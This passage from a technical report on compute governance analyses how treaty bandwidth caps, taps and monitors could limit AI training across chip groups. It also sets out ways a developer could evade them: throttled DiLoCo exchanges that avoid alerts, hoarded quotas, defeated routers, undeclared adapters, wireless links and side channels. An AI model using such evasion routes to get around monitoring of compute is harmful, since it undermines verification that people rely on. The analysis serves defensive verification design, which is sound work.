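DeepSeek's methods can't make up for a reduction of that size. Let *C* be the time that a training step spends on computation and *M* the time it spends on communication. One after the other, they take *C* + *M*. With perfect overlap, the step takes as long as the longer of the two:

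max(*C*, *M*)

In DeepSeek's case *M* was about equal to *C*, so overlap could reduce the time from 2*C* to *C*, which is the most it can ever save. If the links were a thousand times slower, *M* would be 1,000*C*, and overlap would reduce the time from 1,001*C* to 1,000*C*. DeepSeek says the method continues to work for larger models as long as the ratio of computation to communication stays constant.

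The other savings were also modest. Restricting each token to four servers instead of eight halves the traffic at best, and the 8-bit format reduces a round trip from four bytes per number to three. Together they cut expert traffic between servers by at most a factor of 2.7, or a little over five if overlap also saves as much as it can.

These savings also apply mainly to expert traffic, which would never cross the boundary of a permitted group, because V3's experts occupied 64 GPUs and would fit inside one group of 72. Gradients would cross the boundary, but DeepSeek kept those at higher precision.

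The export rule also narrowed the gap between a cluster's fast and slow links, whereas a treaty limit would widen it. An H100's NVLink is nine times as fast in each direction as a 50-gigabyte-per-second network adapter, while an H800's is four times as fast.

DeepSeek changed the design of its V3 model to suit the links between chips, including which experts a token may use. An estimate that assumes today's models and training programs will therefore overstate how much a limit would slow a developer who has had time to adapt. The size of the error is uncertain, so a treaty cap would need a wide safety margin.

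### NVIDIA's mining limiter

Cryptocurrency mining is a contest in which computers make huge numbers of guesses and the winner receives newly created currency. In early 2021, mining Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, was so profitable that miners were buying gaming cards faster than shops could restock them. NVIDIA wanted the cards to go to gamers, so when it launched the GeForce RTX 3060 that February, it included a limiter that recognised the pattern of Ethereum mining and roughly halved the card's mining speed without affecting games. NVIDIA said that the driver, the card's firmware and the chip checked one another to prevent owners from removing the limiter.

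The limit held for less than three weeks after the card went on sale. In March, NVIDIA published a test version of its driver that mistakenly lifted the limit on some set-ups. The company withdrew the driver, but people already had copies.

In May 2021 NVIDIA began to sell several models with a revised limiter, labelled "Lite Hash Rate". By August, mining programs had recovered about 70% of full speed. In February 2022, hackers stole internal data from NVIDIA and demanded, among other things, that it remove the limiter. That May, NiceHash, a mining company, released software that restored full speed on most of the limited cards. The revised limiter had lasted about a year, longer than the previous version, though mining programs had partly bypassed it for most of that time. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, which removed the reason for the limiter.

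Some causes of this failure wouldn't apply to a link limit. The mining limiter had to detect mining, and some mining programs regained speed by keeping their activity just below the level that triggered it. A bandwidth cap limits the data rate for training and inference alike, so disguising the work gains the owner nothing unless it also reduces the traffic.

The other causes would also affect any limit that a vendor implements in firmware and drivers. The vendor has to keep publishing new drivers, and a single approved version without the limit can unlock every card that accepts it. Withdrawing that version doesn't help, because owners who have it can decline to update. Owners also have the hardware at home and unlimited time to experiment, and once one of them finds a way around the limit, all the others can download it. Miners had a direct financial reason to look for one, as would an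 AI developer whose chips a treaty had slowed.

The H800's limit on link speed seems to have been much harder to bypass. DeepSeek's engineers customised very low-level instructions for the chip but still worked within the reduced NVLink speed. This is only weak evidence, because there is no sign that they tried to restore the original speed. CNAS warns that commercial mechanisms of this kind usually aren't built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. Such an attacker, for example a state, could open the chips in a laboratory, whereas Ethereum miners worked mostly with software.

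A limit that can't be reprogrammed can't keep up with changes in how developers train models. CNAS therefore wants the exporter to be able to update a link limit's parameters, and V3 is an example of how quickly training methods change. But an exporter that can tighten the limit with a signed update can also loosen it with one, by mistake or under pressure. Petrie and colleagues propose requiring several governments to sign every update, which would make an accident like the one in March 2021 less likely. The chips would also have to stop working without regular updates, as they would in flexHEG. Otherwise, an owner who had received a faulty version could keep it for good.

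## How low must a bandwidth cap be to stop training but allow use?

A bandwidth cap has to fall between two data rates. If it is below the peak traffic of honest inference, lawful users have to wait. If it is too close to the rate that training needs, a developer can train across several groups of chips with little delay. Let *I* be a group's peak inference traffic and *T* the rate at which groups could train together at full speed. Let *S* be the slowdown factor the treaty aims for: the chip-hours a training run needs under the cap, divided by those it needs without it. The cap *B* then has to satisfy

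*I* < *B* ≤ *T* ÷ *S*

For example, if groups need 100 megabytes a second to train at full speed and the treaty aims for a hundredfold slowdown, the cap can't exceed 1 megabyte a second. The formula favours the developer by assuming that chips keep computing while data cross the link.

Published caps for groups of roughly 100 chips differ by a factor of more than a thousand, mainly because they are based on very different estimates of *I*. Even the loosest cap allows each chip less than a hundred-thousandth of the 2022 export threshold.

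### The 2024 calculation for 128 chips

Scher and Thiergart use Llama 3.1 to derive a cap for groups of 128 H100s, though they call their numbers illustrative. They chose 128 because Meta used that many chips per copy of the model for most of the training, and because a group that size should also be large enough for efficient inference. A much larger group would allow too much training inside it.

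For inference, they start from Meta's report that 16 GPUs can read about 5,000 tokens of users' prompts a second. Scaled up to 128 chips, at 17 bits per token, that gives

5,000 ÷ 16 × 128 × 17 ÷ 8 = 85,000 bytes per second.

The same 16 GPUs write answers more slowly, at about 1,000 tokens a second, so only 17 kilobytes a second would leave the group. Scher and Thiergart use the higher figure for both directions but suggest that a real treaty could cap each separately. As a check, they calculate that a group reads 45 kilobytes of text a second during training.

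Ordinary training needs 131 gigabytes a second in each direction, but a developer trying to get around a cap would train differently. Scher and Thiergart assume that its groups exchange results a hundred times less often and compress them a hundredfold. Each group then sends 8.12 gigabytes every 620 seconds, or 13.1 megabytes a second. The two reductions come from separate experiments, one on small models and the other on fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), and Scher and Thiergart admit that multiplying them is imprecise.

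For a hundredfold slowdown, the cap therefore has to be between 85 and 131 kilobytes a second. The proposed cap is 125 kilobytes a second, or 1 megabit a second. This would slow ordinary training by a factor of about a million, but it is only about 50% more than honest inference needs.

That margin is too small in practice. It holds only if text travels as bare token numbers, but an ordinary web service adds encryption and formatting. If each token took up 12 bytes instead of about two, the same 40,000 tokens a second would need 480 kilobytes a second, almost four times the cap. Chips have also become faster. Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume 10,000 tokens a second per chip for 2026 hardware. At that rate, 128 chips would need about 2.6 megabytes a second even at two bytes per token. Scher and Thiergart expected their cap to need revision, and they suggested smaller groups for operators who want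 higher throughput.

### A cap for a rack of 72 chips

*Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a 2026 design brief from Lucid Computing, recommends a cap of 1 gigabit (125 megabytes) a second in each direction for a group consisting of one GB200 rack with 72 GPUs. This cap is exactly a thousand times the 2024 figure. The rack serves a model of about 6 trillion parameters, which is Lucid's estimate of the size of Anthropic's Claude Fable.

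Instead of using measured traffic, Lucid Computing calculates the most text the rack could possibly process. It assumes that the rack achieves 3.6 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, half its theoretical maximum, and that reading one token takes 8 × 10¹¹ operations:

3.6 × 10¹⁷ ÷ (8 × 10¹¹) = 450,000 tokens per second

At four bytes of text per token, 1.8 megabytes a second enter the rack. Encryption, web formatting and repeated transmissions could triple that to between 5 and 6. Images use the most bandwidth, at 50 to 150 bytes per token, so a rack that mostly processes images could take in 30 to 60 megabytes a second. Much less data comes out, because the rack can generate only about 100,000 tokens a second. That makes 1 to 2 megabytes with formatting, or up to 10 if it returns embeddings (long lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text). The cap is therefore at least twice the highest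 legitimate traffic. It applies to the average over 60 seconds, so short bursts can exceed it.

Lucid Computing then estimates that, under the cap, training a new model ten times the size of the one the racks serve would slow by a factor of at least 350. Part of that slowdown comes from a second measure, a router that sends each request to a random rack so that racks can't easily pass data to chosen partners. If an operator defeated the router, the factor could fall to about 25. Raising the cap to 10 gigabits a second would divide every estimate by ten. An AI research tool generated the whole analysis, and at the time of the brief nobody had built or attacked the design.

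The cap would do far less against a model that fits inside one rack. Under Scher and Thiergart's assumptions, a low-communication run of Llama 3.1 needs 13.1 megabytes a second for each group of 128 H100s. By Lucid Computing's figures, a GB200 rack would train about 5.6 times as fast as such a group, so it would have to exchange results 5.6 times as often:

13.1 × 5.6 ≈ 74 megabytes per second

This is below the cap of 125, so the cap wouldn't slow the run. Lucid Computing says its design targets only models larger than those the racks serve, but it also says the cap and the router would still prevent smaller runs from using several racks efficiently. The calculation suggests that the cap wouldn't prevent this. Random routing may not help much either, because in this kind of training every rack needs the same averaged update.

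A lower cap would help, but on this hardware the two conditions conflict. If the rack handled only text, without any formatting, its peak traffic would be 1.8 megabytes a second. A cap at that level would slow the low-communication run by a factor of

74 ÷ 1.8 ≈ 41,

well short of a hundred. Compressing the text would reopen the gap. Scher and Thiergart think that compression could get tokens below one bit each. That looks optimistic, but at three bits per token the peak would be about 170 kilobytes a second, and a cap just above it would slow the run more than 400 times. A treaty might therefore require operators to compress text before it crosses the boundary. Images are much harder to shrink, so racks that handle them would need a higher cap or closer inspection.

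### Average traffic or peak traffic?

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a website for AI safety research), uses data on actual use to derive a cap close to the 2024 one. According to the post, Google processed 480 trillion tokens a month with the equivalent of about 3 million H100s. Divided among racks of about 100 H100-equivalents, that is roughly 6,000 tokens, or 20 kilobytes, a second per rack. (The post gives 12 billion tokens a second, evidently by mistake.) It proposes a cap of 100 kilobytes a second per rack.

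Lucid Computing's peak of 450,000 tokens a second is 75 times this average. Both figures could be right, because Google's average covers all of its chips, including those training models or waiting for work, while a rack that only reads long documents could come much closer to its peak. A cap based on the average would slow down the busiest racks, while one based on the peak would give every other rack spare capacity that a developer could use for training. Scher and Thiergart suggest tailoring the cap to each group's declared work, such as a very low outgoing rate for chips that write long answers. This would waste less capacity, but the verifier would have to learn more about what the chips are for.

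### A test on four GPUs

These caps all come from calculations. Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured traffic on real hardware, but only on two rented servers with two A100 GPUs each. The GPUs inside a server communicated over PCIe at about 32 gigabytes a second, roughly a twentieth of the NVLink speed in a normal training server. Ordinary Ethernet connected the two servers at 100 gigabits a second. Every 15 seconds, a program on each server recorded the bytes and packets sent and received. Most of the results are five-minute averages.

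| Workload | Model | Traffic between servers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Llama 3.1 8B, and a 3.7-billion-parameter Mixtral with experts | 2–3 GB/s |
| Answering in text | Llama 2 70B | about 10 kB/s |
| Generating images | Stable Diffusion XL | peaks near 700 kB/s |
| Generating five-second videos | Wan2.2 | lower than for images, with long gaps |
| Low-communication training | Llama 3.1 8B | none, then bursts of 150–200 MB/s |

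Sarbakysh and Moskvin used these results to choose a limit of 1 megabyte a second between servers. All the inference workloads stayed below it once the model had loaded, and all the training runs exceeded it. They also set an alert for more than 2 gigabytes of traffic in an hour.

The low-communication run was an attempt to evade the monitor using DiLoCo, a method in which each server trains its own copy of the model and the servers combine their results only occasionally, here every 500 steps. This cut total traffic between the servers from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The monitor still flagged the run because each exchange caused a burst far above 1 megabyte a second.

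The test's setup partly explains the gap between training and text inference. Llama 2 70B takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it fit in one server's 160 gigabytes of GPU memory and little data had to move between the two servers. Lawful users would have to run models this way under a link limit, so the result fairly represents compliant use. But it doesn't show what would happen with models that need more chips than a group contains.

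The load was also very light. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's text workload had one request every two seconds, with answers of about 500 words. The image workload ran at the same rate, so each image was about 1.4 megabytes. A server producing one image a second would have exceeded the limit.

The ordinary training runs split the model's parameters across all four GPUs, so the servers had to exchange parameters as well as gradients at every step. This added to their traffic, but the gap between training and inference traffic is so large that the addition hardly matters.

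Detecting the DiLoCo run is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the developer in the test didn't try to hide the bursts. A real developer would send the same data slowly, in the background. At a steady 1 megabyte a second, 100 gigabytes would take about 28 hours. The ordinary run moved 10 terabytes at about 2 gigabytes a second, so it must have lasted around an hour and a half. If both runs covered the same amount of training, the limit would have slowed this developer by a factor of about 20. Compressing the exchanges a hundredfold, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin didn't try, would have removed most of that delay.

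They are frank about the weaknesses of their work and list many of them:

- Four GPUs in two servers are far from a production cluster, and the small models used few of the usual kinds of parallelism.
- They didn't test research experiments, which take up a large share of developers' chips, or other uses such as weather simulation.
- They left out common techniques for making inference more efficient, and didn't observe a working data centre.
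- With readings only every 15 seconds, a developer could send data between them and avoid the alert on the data rate, though not the one on hourly volume.
- The monitor covered only the main Ethernet connection and PCIe. A complete one would include every network port and the separate network that administrators use.
- They chose the limit partly by looking at the graphs, and can't yet calculate the right value for a new workload.

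Since the software monitor is easy to spoof, the test doesn't show that a limit would hold against a developer who controls the machines. The test mainly confirms that ordinary training and simple inference look very different on real equipment, even with cheap off-the-shelf monitoring.

### Comparing the caps

| Group | Cap in each direction | Per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 128 H100s (2024 calculation) | 125 kB/s | about 1 kB/s |
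| Rack of about 100 H100-equivalents | 100 kB/s | about 1 kB/s |
| Server with two A100s (2026 test) | 1 MB/s | 0.5 MB/s |
| Rack of 72 GB200 GPUs | 125 MB/s | 1.7 MB/s |

Per chip, the test's limit and Lucid Computing's cap differ only by a factor of about 3.5, and both are hundreds of times looser than the other two. They are close mostly by coincidence, because Sarbakysh and Moskvin applied their limit to a server with two GPUs and didn't propose multiplying it for larger groups. For groups in general, they suggest 1 to 10 megabits (0.125 to 1.25 megabytes) a second. But they also estimate that a rack of 72 GPUs needs about 1.4 megabytes a second for inference alone, slightly more than the top of that range.

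A per-chip bandwidth cap is a poor basis for a treaty. Doubling the number of chips in a group roughly doubles the text it can process, but the gradient it has to exchange stays the same size. Under a per-chip cap, a larger group would have more total bandwidth and could exchange that gradient more often. The treaty would therefore have to fix the group size and the group's cap together.

Thresholds for deciding which chips a treaty covers can be much higher. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes a draft agreement that treats separate machines as one cluster if their combined bandwidth exceeds 25 gigabits a second, which is 25 times Lucid Computing's cap. The threshold determines which clusters have to register, and MIRI points out that it leaves room for distributed training over slower links.

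### Loading a model through a capped link

A group of chips has to load a model before it can serve anyone, and the model is much larger than the text it processes. Under Scher and Thiergart's cap, loading Llama 3.1 would take about 75 days. In the 2026 test, loading the model exceeded the limit of 1 megabyte a second. At that rate, loading the 140 gigabytes of Llama 2 70B would take 39 hours. Even under Lucid Computing's cap, loading a 6-terabyte model would take more than 13 hours. Operators regularly replace models and restart machines, so any workable cap needs an exception for loading.

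Scher and Thiergart propose network equipment with a physical switch between two speeds, such as 1 megabit and 400 gigabits a second, watched by inspectors and cameras. They suggest allowing the fast setting about once every 48 hours, and Llama 3.1 would load in about 16 seconds at that speed. But groups could also use that time to exchange training results. In one minute at 400 gigabits a second, a group could send 3 terabytes, several times the full gradient of Llama 3.1. A group would complete about 28,000 ordinary training steps in the 48 hours between exchanges, compared with 500 in the DiLoCo test. Training might suffer badly from such long gaps, but a treaty shouldn't depend on that.

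Lifting the cap only for incoming data would be safer. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that loading a model only requires a group to receive data, whereas groups that train together must also send it. If outgoing data were always capped, a group could load a model quickly but would still need weeks to send a full gradient.

They also suggest a trusted server at the boundary, which would check that a model is permitted before passing it on at full speed. The Alignment Forum post proposes something similar, with a list of approved models that don't count towards the limit. The check would stop a developer from disguising training results as a model. However, it could require the developer to place the model, its most valuable secret, on a machine that the verifier has examined, and avoiding this was one attraction of a link limit. Comparing a cryptographic fingerprint of the model with a registered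 one would reveal less, but the parties would still have to agree on which models to register.

### Hard limits, alerts and quotas

A rule of "1 megabyte a second" can mean several things. With a *hard limit*, the equipment never transmits faster than the cap, and any excess data wait or are lost. The verifier doesn't need to measure short bursts, because none can exceed the cap, but bursts of lawful traffic are also delayed, for instance when many users send images at once.

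An *alert* lets the data through and tells someone about it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's monitor worked this way, so the DiLoCo run's bursts of up to 200 megabytes a second still crossed the link. An alert does not hinder lawful users, and since large training runs take weeks, a warning within the hour would be early enough. But it is only useful if the readings are genuine and the verifier has the power to investigate, and a state that had decided to break the treaty could ignore it.

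A *total-volume quota* limits the bytes that cross the link in a given period, regardless of their speed. Sarbakysh and Moskvin used 2 gigabytes an hour as the threshold for an alert, but equipment could also enforce it as a quota. A running total includes all data sent between readings. Their quota is also stricter than their speed limit, since it averages 0.56 megabytes a second. Lucid Computing's cap of 7.5 gigabytes a minute is also a quota, but over a very short period.

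If a quota covers several days, like the long average that Petrie and colleagues considered for flexHEG, a developer could save up the allowance meant for loading the model and use it for an occasional exchange of training results. This would help the developer less than one might expect, because under a hard limit at the same average rate, copies that train independently could send the same volume of results slowly in the background. But an allowance large enough for loading must be at least as large as the model, which is about the size of one uncompressed gradient, so a quota meant for loading should apply only to incoming data.

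## Where in a data centre can the limit be enforced?

Data from an AI chip passes through several pieces of equipment on its way out of the building, and any of them could apply a cap. Devices closer to the chip handle more of its traffic, but a data centre needs more of them. The numbers in the table are for 200,000 GPUs in GB300 racks, each with 18 server trays and nine switch trays.

| Point | Traffic it could limit | Who has to cooperate | Works with existing machines? | Devices needed |
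|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Everything the chip sends | Chip maker | No | 200,000 |
| Adapter or DPU in the server | Everything leaving the tray except over NVLink | Owner, adapter maker | Yes | 50,000 |
| Switch inside the rack | NVLink traffic | Switch maker | Probably not | 25,000 |
| Group's uplink | Everything between groups | Owner | Yes, after rewiring | 2,800 |
| Building's outside connection | Traffic between buildings | Owner | Yes | About 150 |

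The group's uplink is probably the best place for a bandwidth cap. It is the furthest point from the chip where a cap still covers all the traffic between groups, and the owner can install the equipment without a chip maker's help.

### The chip and the server

A limit inside the chip, such as the fixed set, applies to every connection, so an extra adapter can't bypass it. But only the chip maker can build it in, and nobody can add it to chips already in use. Nobody knows yet what it would cost.

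The next place to enforce the limit is the network adapter, the card that connects a server to the network. A data processing unit (DPU) is an adapter with its own processor, memory and operating system, so it can count and slow traffic without relying on the server's software. NVIDIA rates its BlueField-3 DPU at 400 gigabits a second. AMD describes a way to install its own DPU in line with the network connection, where it takes only power from the server and needs no software installed there. This would make the DPU fairly easy to add to existing machines.

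Amodo Design, a British hardware engineering company, built a limiter of this kind in 2026. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that the prototype used DPUs to limit the bandwidth of each server tray. They describe it as a success but give no figures for its speed, cost or workloads. The prototype is some evidence that DPUs can apply a limit, but not that they would prevent the machines' owner, who normally also administers the DPUs, from bypassing it.

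A limit in the DPU can also miss the most important traffic, because AI servers often have separate adapters for separate networks. AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* describes a design in which the DPU serves the front-end network, which carries users' requests, and a different adapter connects the GPUs to those in other servers. The operator would have to disconnect these GPU adapters or put a limiter on each one.

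A tray is also smaller than a permitted group. NVLink traffic doesn't pass through the DPU, so the trays in a GB300 rack could still work together at full speed. But if Lucid Computing's cap of 125 megabytes a second were split evenly among the 18 trays, each would get about 7, and a busy tray couldn't use an idle tray's share. Groups of H100s larger than one eight-GPU server rely on the network between servers, so a limit on every server would leave groups too small to run the largest models efficiently.

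A software monitor like the one Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested is much cheaper than any of this. They estimate that it would take a couple of person-weeks of engineering and no spending on equipment. However, the verifier has to trust the owner.

### The switch inside the rack

Limiting the switches inside a rack only makes sense if a permitted group is smaller than the rack. That situation may become more common, because manufacturers keep enlarging the fast zone. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note from April 2026, expects NVIDIA's to grow from 72 GPUs to 576. Google's pods of TPUs (its own AI chips) can already contain more than 9,000 chips. A cap on a pod's uplink would not restrict a training run that fits inside the pod, and Cankaya points out that an entire frontier run could.

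The links inside a rack are hard to monitor because they are copper. Optical fibre carries light, and a simple glass splitter can send part of it to a second device. A copper signal at these speeds is so degraded by the end of the cable that a device has to receive it, reconstruct it and send it on. Cankaya considers two ways to do this:

- The switch maker could add circuits that copy some of the traffic to an inspector's port. This would take up little space on the switch chip and wouldn't delay the traffic, but nobody except the maker can modify the chip.
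- Someone could insert a retimer into the cable. Doubleword's *NVLink, NVSwitch, and all that* describes a retimer as a receiver and a transmitter back to back, which decode the bits and send them afresh. Current models add about 60 nanoseconds each time. The retimer's maker would still have to add an output for inspectors.

Cankaya expects either method to be expensive and to need at least a year before manufacturing could begin.

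Enforcing a limit is simpler than making a copy because operators can already divide the GPUs in a rack into partitions, so the switch maker might only have to lock an existing setting. But the lock would need the same sort of protection as a lock inside the chip, and owners of existing switches might have to replace them.

### The group's uplink

A cap on the uplink works with any brand of chip, and ordinary network equipment can apply it. It is harder to apply in today's data centres because a group has more than one uplink. Each of the 72 GPUs in a GB300 rack has its own 800-gigabit connection to the network between racks.

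For inference on a model that fits in one rack, none of those 72 connections is necessary. The operator could unplug them all and leave one slow connection for users' requests. An inspector can see whether a cable is there, which is easier than checking how a connection is configured. A group of 128 H100s is harder to inspect, because its 16 servers need fast cables between them. Inspectors would have to trace those cables and check that the group's switches have no connection to another group.

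The equipment is cheap, at a rough upper estimate of $5,900 per rack. The estimate uses Cankaya's prices for recording devices: $5,000 for an FPGA (a chip whose circuits the buyer can configure) and $450 for each of two optical transceivers.

2,800 racks × $5,900 ≈ $16 million

That is a little under 0.2% of the $9.3 billion that Cankaya cites as the cost of Colossus 1, a large data centre belonging to the AI company xAI. These parts can handle 400 gigabits a second, 400 times Lucid Computing's cap, so slower and cheaper ones would be enough. The estimate excludes the cost of rewiring, installation and inspections.

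The exact position of the limiter affects how low the cap can be. Cankaya calculates that a unit of 256 H100-class GPUs can write about 385,000 tokens a second. A common format for streaming answers to users wraps every token in about 250 bytes of text, so the unit would send

385,000 × 250 bytes ≈ 96 megabytes per second.

At two bytes per token, the same answers would take only 0.77 megabytes a second, so the cap for outgoing text can be about 125 times lower if the computer that adds the wrapping is on the far side of the limiter. This arrangement has almost no drawbacks and would remove much of the need for a higher cap that the earlier calculations showed.

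Lucid Computing, which sells verification technology, designed its cap as part of a larger layout, still untested at publication, which works like this:

1. The operator divides its machines into groups just large enough to serve a model of an agreed maximum size. The limits also cover the memory and storage in each group.
2. A device on each group's uplink keeps its average traffic below the cap.
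3. Groups have no direct connection to one another. Every request goes through a shared router, which assigns it to a group at random.
4. A group only receives requests and returns answers. If the model wants to search the web, it says so in its answer. A computer outside the group does the search and submits the result as a new request, which may go to a different group.

To see how the random router gets in the way of traffic between two groups, suppose that group A has data for group B. The data can leave A in an answer, and a computer outside can submit them again as a request. With 100 groups behind the router, the request has only a 1% chance of reaching B. Even after 100 attempts, the chance that at least one has arrived is

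1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%,

and every failed attempt uses up part of another group's incoming allowance. The router doesn't randomise answers, though, so a computer outside can easily collect results from all the groups.

### The building's outside connection

The easiest place to install equipment is where the fibres leave the data centre, because there are few of them. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that Anthropic's security measures already include limits on outgoing bandwidth, which make it harder for a thief to copy a model.

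A cap here wouldn't stop all 200,000 GPUs in the building from training one model together, though. It may not even do much to stop training across several buildings. Cankaya estimates that answers to users from 200,000 GPUs would take up about 600 gigabits (75 gigabytes) a second in the wordy streaming format. If the cap allowed that much traffic, two buildings could each add up their gradients internally and exchange only the totals. For the 671-billion-parameter model discussed earlier, each exchange would take about 18 seconds, compared with ten seconds for an ordinary training step.

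If only bare tokens crossed the boundary, the cap could be lowered to about 0.6 gigabytes a second. That would make ordinary training between buildings more than 200 times slower. It would not affect training inside a single building, so the outside connection is better suited to recording traffic than to limiting it.

### Recording traffic instead of limiting it

A network tap gives the verifier evidence of what the chips have been doing. In Cankaya's scheme, the tap calculates a hash of the network data (a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the data) and adds the time and a digital signature. The owner stores the data itself. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes, and the owner has to supply the matching data to a secure facility. The facility checks the data against the work the owner declared and may run that work again.

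Recording can therefore provide evidence that a cap can't. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* makes taps the default source of evidence, and the records are expected to identify each forward pass and the hardware that ran it. An inspector could use them to check which model a group was serving. But a cap slows a forbidden training run immediately, while a record only helps to expose it afterwards.

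The secure facility is the hard part. Harack and colleagues think a combination of special hardware in data centres and a jointly verified facility is possible within a few years, with a serious effort. Lucid Computing argues that a cap would be quicker to deploy because nobody would have to repeat the work exactly or hand over a model to be checked.

The cost of taps depends on where they go. For the outside connection, Cankaya allows for 100 times the estimated user traffic, or 60,000 gigabits a second:

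150 FPGAs × $5,000 + 300 transceivers × $450 = $885,000

This is about 0.01% of the cost of Colossus 1. With less spare capacity, the cost would be well below that, so the note's summary gives a figure of under 0.01%. The German stock exchange already uses dozens of similar devices to keep exact records of trading traffic.

Inside the data centre, Cankaya estimates that taps would cost 0.3–0.5% of the data centre's total for the storage network and 0.2–1.5% for the optical links between GPUs. For a data centre the size of Colossus 1, the taps between GPUs would cost roughly $19 million to $140 million. These dollar figures are only a guide, because the note describes the percentages as shares of upfront cost in one place and of total cost of ownership, which includes running costs, in another. The lower end of the GPU range applies to links between large sections of the cluster. Taps closer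 to the GPUs cost more, partly because splitting the light weakens the signal and some older types of fibre would need new transceivers. Even then, the taps between GPUs would record only random samples of the traffic.

In *Network Traffic Hashing*, Amodo Design tested ways to hash network traffic, with a target of 400 gigabits a second, about the speed of one fast link between racks. A BlueField-3 DPU reached only 162 gigabits a second, because its memory had to handle every packet twice. A server with 32 processor cores could reach the target if the packets were at least about 4,000 bytes long. No method kept up with the smallest packets, which a full link carries at a rate of nearly 600 million a second. Amodo concludes that a data centre with more than 10,000 links would probably need FPGAs or custom chips, since otherwise almost every link would need its own server.

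Limiting traffic is much less work than hashing it, because the device only has to count bytes and hold some back. A limit also makes recording easier. If each rack's uplink carries at most 1 gigabit a second, a device that can hash 162 gigabits a second could record the traffic of about 160 racks. A government could start with limits and add recording once the secure facility was ready. Lucid Computing likewise presents its design as a first phase.

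### Devices that neither side has to trust

The owner may fear that a box on the uplink passes secrets to the verifier, and the verifier may fear that the owner has tampered with the box. They could look for a chip they both trust, but chips are hard to inspect after manufacture.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a gateway that doesn't need a processor trusted by both the data centre's owner and the verifier. It is designed for the connection between a data centre and the outside world, where it would record hashes of all the traffic. Each side supplies some of the processors. The line that carries the hashes to the verifier passes through an optical splitter, a piece of glass with no software to hack, which sends a copy of the light to the owner. The owner can then recalculate every hash and confirm that the verifier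 receives nothing else.

The gateway also rewrites certain fields in the packets, such as connection numbers, in which the owner could otherwise hide messages. The new values have to be random. If either side chose them alone, it could hide messages in them, so the two sides use a *coin-flip protocol*. Each picks a number and commits to it, for example by publishing its hash. They reveal and combine the numbers only after both have committed. Neither side can change its number after seeing the other's, so the result is random as long as one of them chose at random.

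The same protocol could make Lucid Computing's router fair. To choose among 100 groups, the verifier and the owner would each commit to a number from 0 to 99, and the router would add the two and keep the last two digits. If the numbers are 71 and 58, the sum is 129 and the request goes to group 29.

A bandwidth limiter needs less machinery than the gateway because it produces no records that could contain secrets. Lucid Computing suggests that each side could install its own limiter, one after the other on the same link. The lower of the two caps then applies, and neither side can raise it alone. But a failure of either device cuts off the group. Cankaya estimates that a unit of 256 GPUs earns about $100,000 a day, so operators would want spare limiters.

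Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration gateway in a few months, with comparatively little spending on parts. The gateway is meant to stop the results of secret computation from leaving the data centre, though they acknowledge that it wouldn't directly prevent the computation itself.

### Paths around the limit

A limit outside the chip only works if the data have no other way out of the group. A verifier therefore has to account for at least these paths:

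- *The storage network.* If two groups can write to and read from the same storage, they can exchange data through it. Nokia's *AI Cluster with Backend Frontend and Storage Networks* (2025) includes both a design with three separate networks and one that merges storage with the front end. Cankaya prefers separate networks, because an inspector can then tell from the wiring what a cable is for.
- *The management network.* Administrators use it to restart and repair servers. Its ports commonly run at 1 gigabit a second, which sounds slow, but one such port per tray would give a rack 18 times the bandwidth that Lucid Computing allows it.
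- *Undeclared adapters and cables.* A server has room for more network cards than its owner may have declared.
- *Wireless equipment.* Modern Wi-Fi can reach a gigabit a second, so even a small radio could matter.
- *Physical side channels.* Machines can leak information through effects that nobody intended for communication, such as small variations in timing.

Side channels probably matter least for a bandwidth limit. Cankaya roughly estimates that hidden messages could get past a tap on the outside connection at about 100 bits a second. At that rate, sending the gradient of the 671-billion-parameter model once would take about 3,400 years, or 34 years if it were compressed a hundredfold. The same leak is more serious for a recording scheme because it could carry about half a million tokens a day, enough for the answers from a secretly run model. Cankaya wants this leakage measured in a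 real data centre and calls it the most important unknown in deciding whether taps on the outside connection are enough.

The faster paths require people to inspect the equipment. Lucid Computing wants inspectors to open the GPU servers at least once and check for undeclared networking parts, especially wireless ones. After that, sealed enclosures would reveal whether anyone had opened a machine, cameras would record any moved cables, and random spot checks would cover what the cameras miss. Lucid Computing also calls for measures against wireless networking.

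The first inspection would be large but manageable. If two inspectors needed half an hour per tray, 50,000 trays would take 50,000 person-hours, or about 25 person-years. A team of 50 could finish in six months. Inspecting the machines as the owner installed them would spread out the work.

Nobody has worked out the physical security in the same detail as the electronics. Cankaya and colleagues assume that someone monitors the building but don't try to work out how, and Lucid Computing leaves a full analysis of physical security out of its brief. The low prices for limiters and taps therefore don't include inspectors, cameras and enclosures, which could easily cost more than the devices they protect.

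## Can separate groups train one model by synchronising rarely?

Low-communication training, in which groups merge their copies of a model only every few dozen or few hundred steps, can reduce traffic enough to fit through the permitted cable, so a developer wouldn't need a hidden one. If the model fits inside one group, a cap of 1 gigabit a second would probably not stop such training. A cap of about 1 megabyte a second would slow some runs greatly and others hardly at all.

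### How DiLoCo works

The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed at Google DeepMind. Suppose that *k* groups all start with the same parameters, *θ*. One round goes like this:

1. Each group takes its own share of the training text and runs *H* ordinary training steps, without exchanging anything with the others. Group *i* ends up with the parameters *θᵢ*.
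2. Each group calculates how far its copy has moved: Δ*ᵢ* = *θ* − *θᵢ*. This accumulated change is the "outer gradient".
3. The groups average their changes: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δ*ₖ*) ÷ *k*.
4. Every group returns to the old *θ* and applies Δ to it. Simply subtracting Δ would give the average of all the copies. DiLoCo instead uses Nesterov momentum, which carries over part of the change from earlier rounds, so the model moves faster in directions that stay the same from round to round.
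5. All the groups now have the same new parameters and start the next round.

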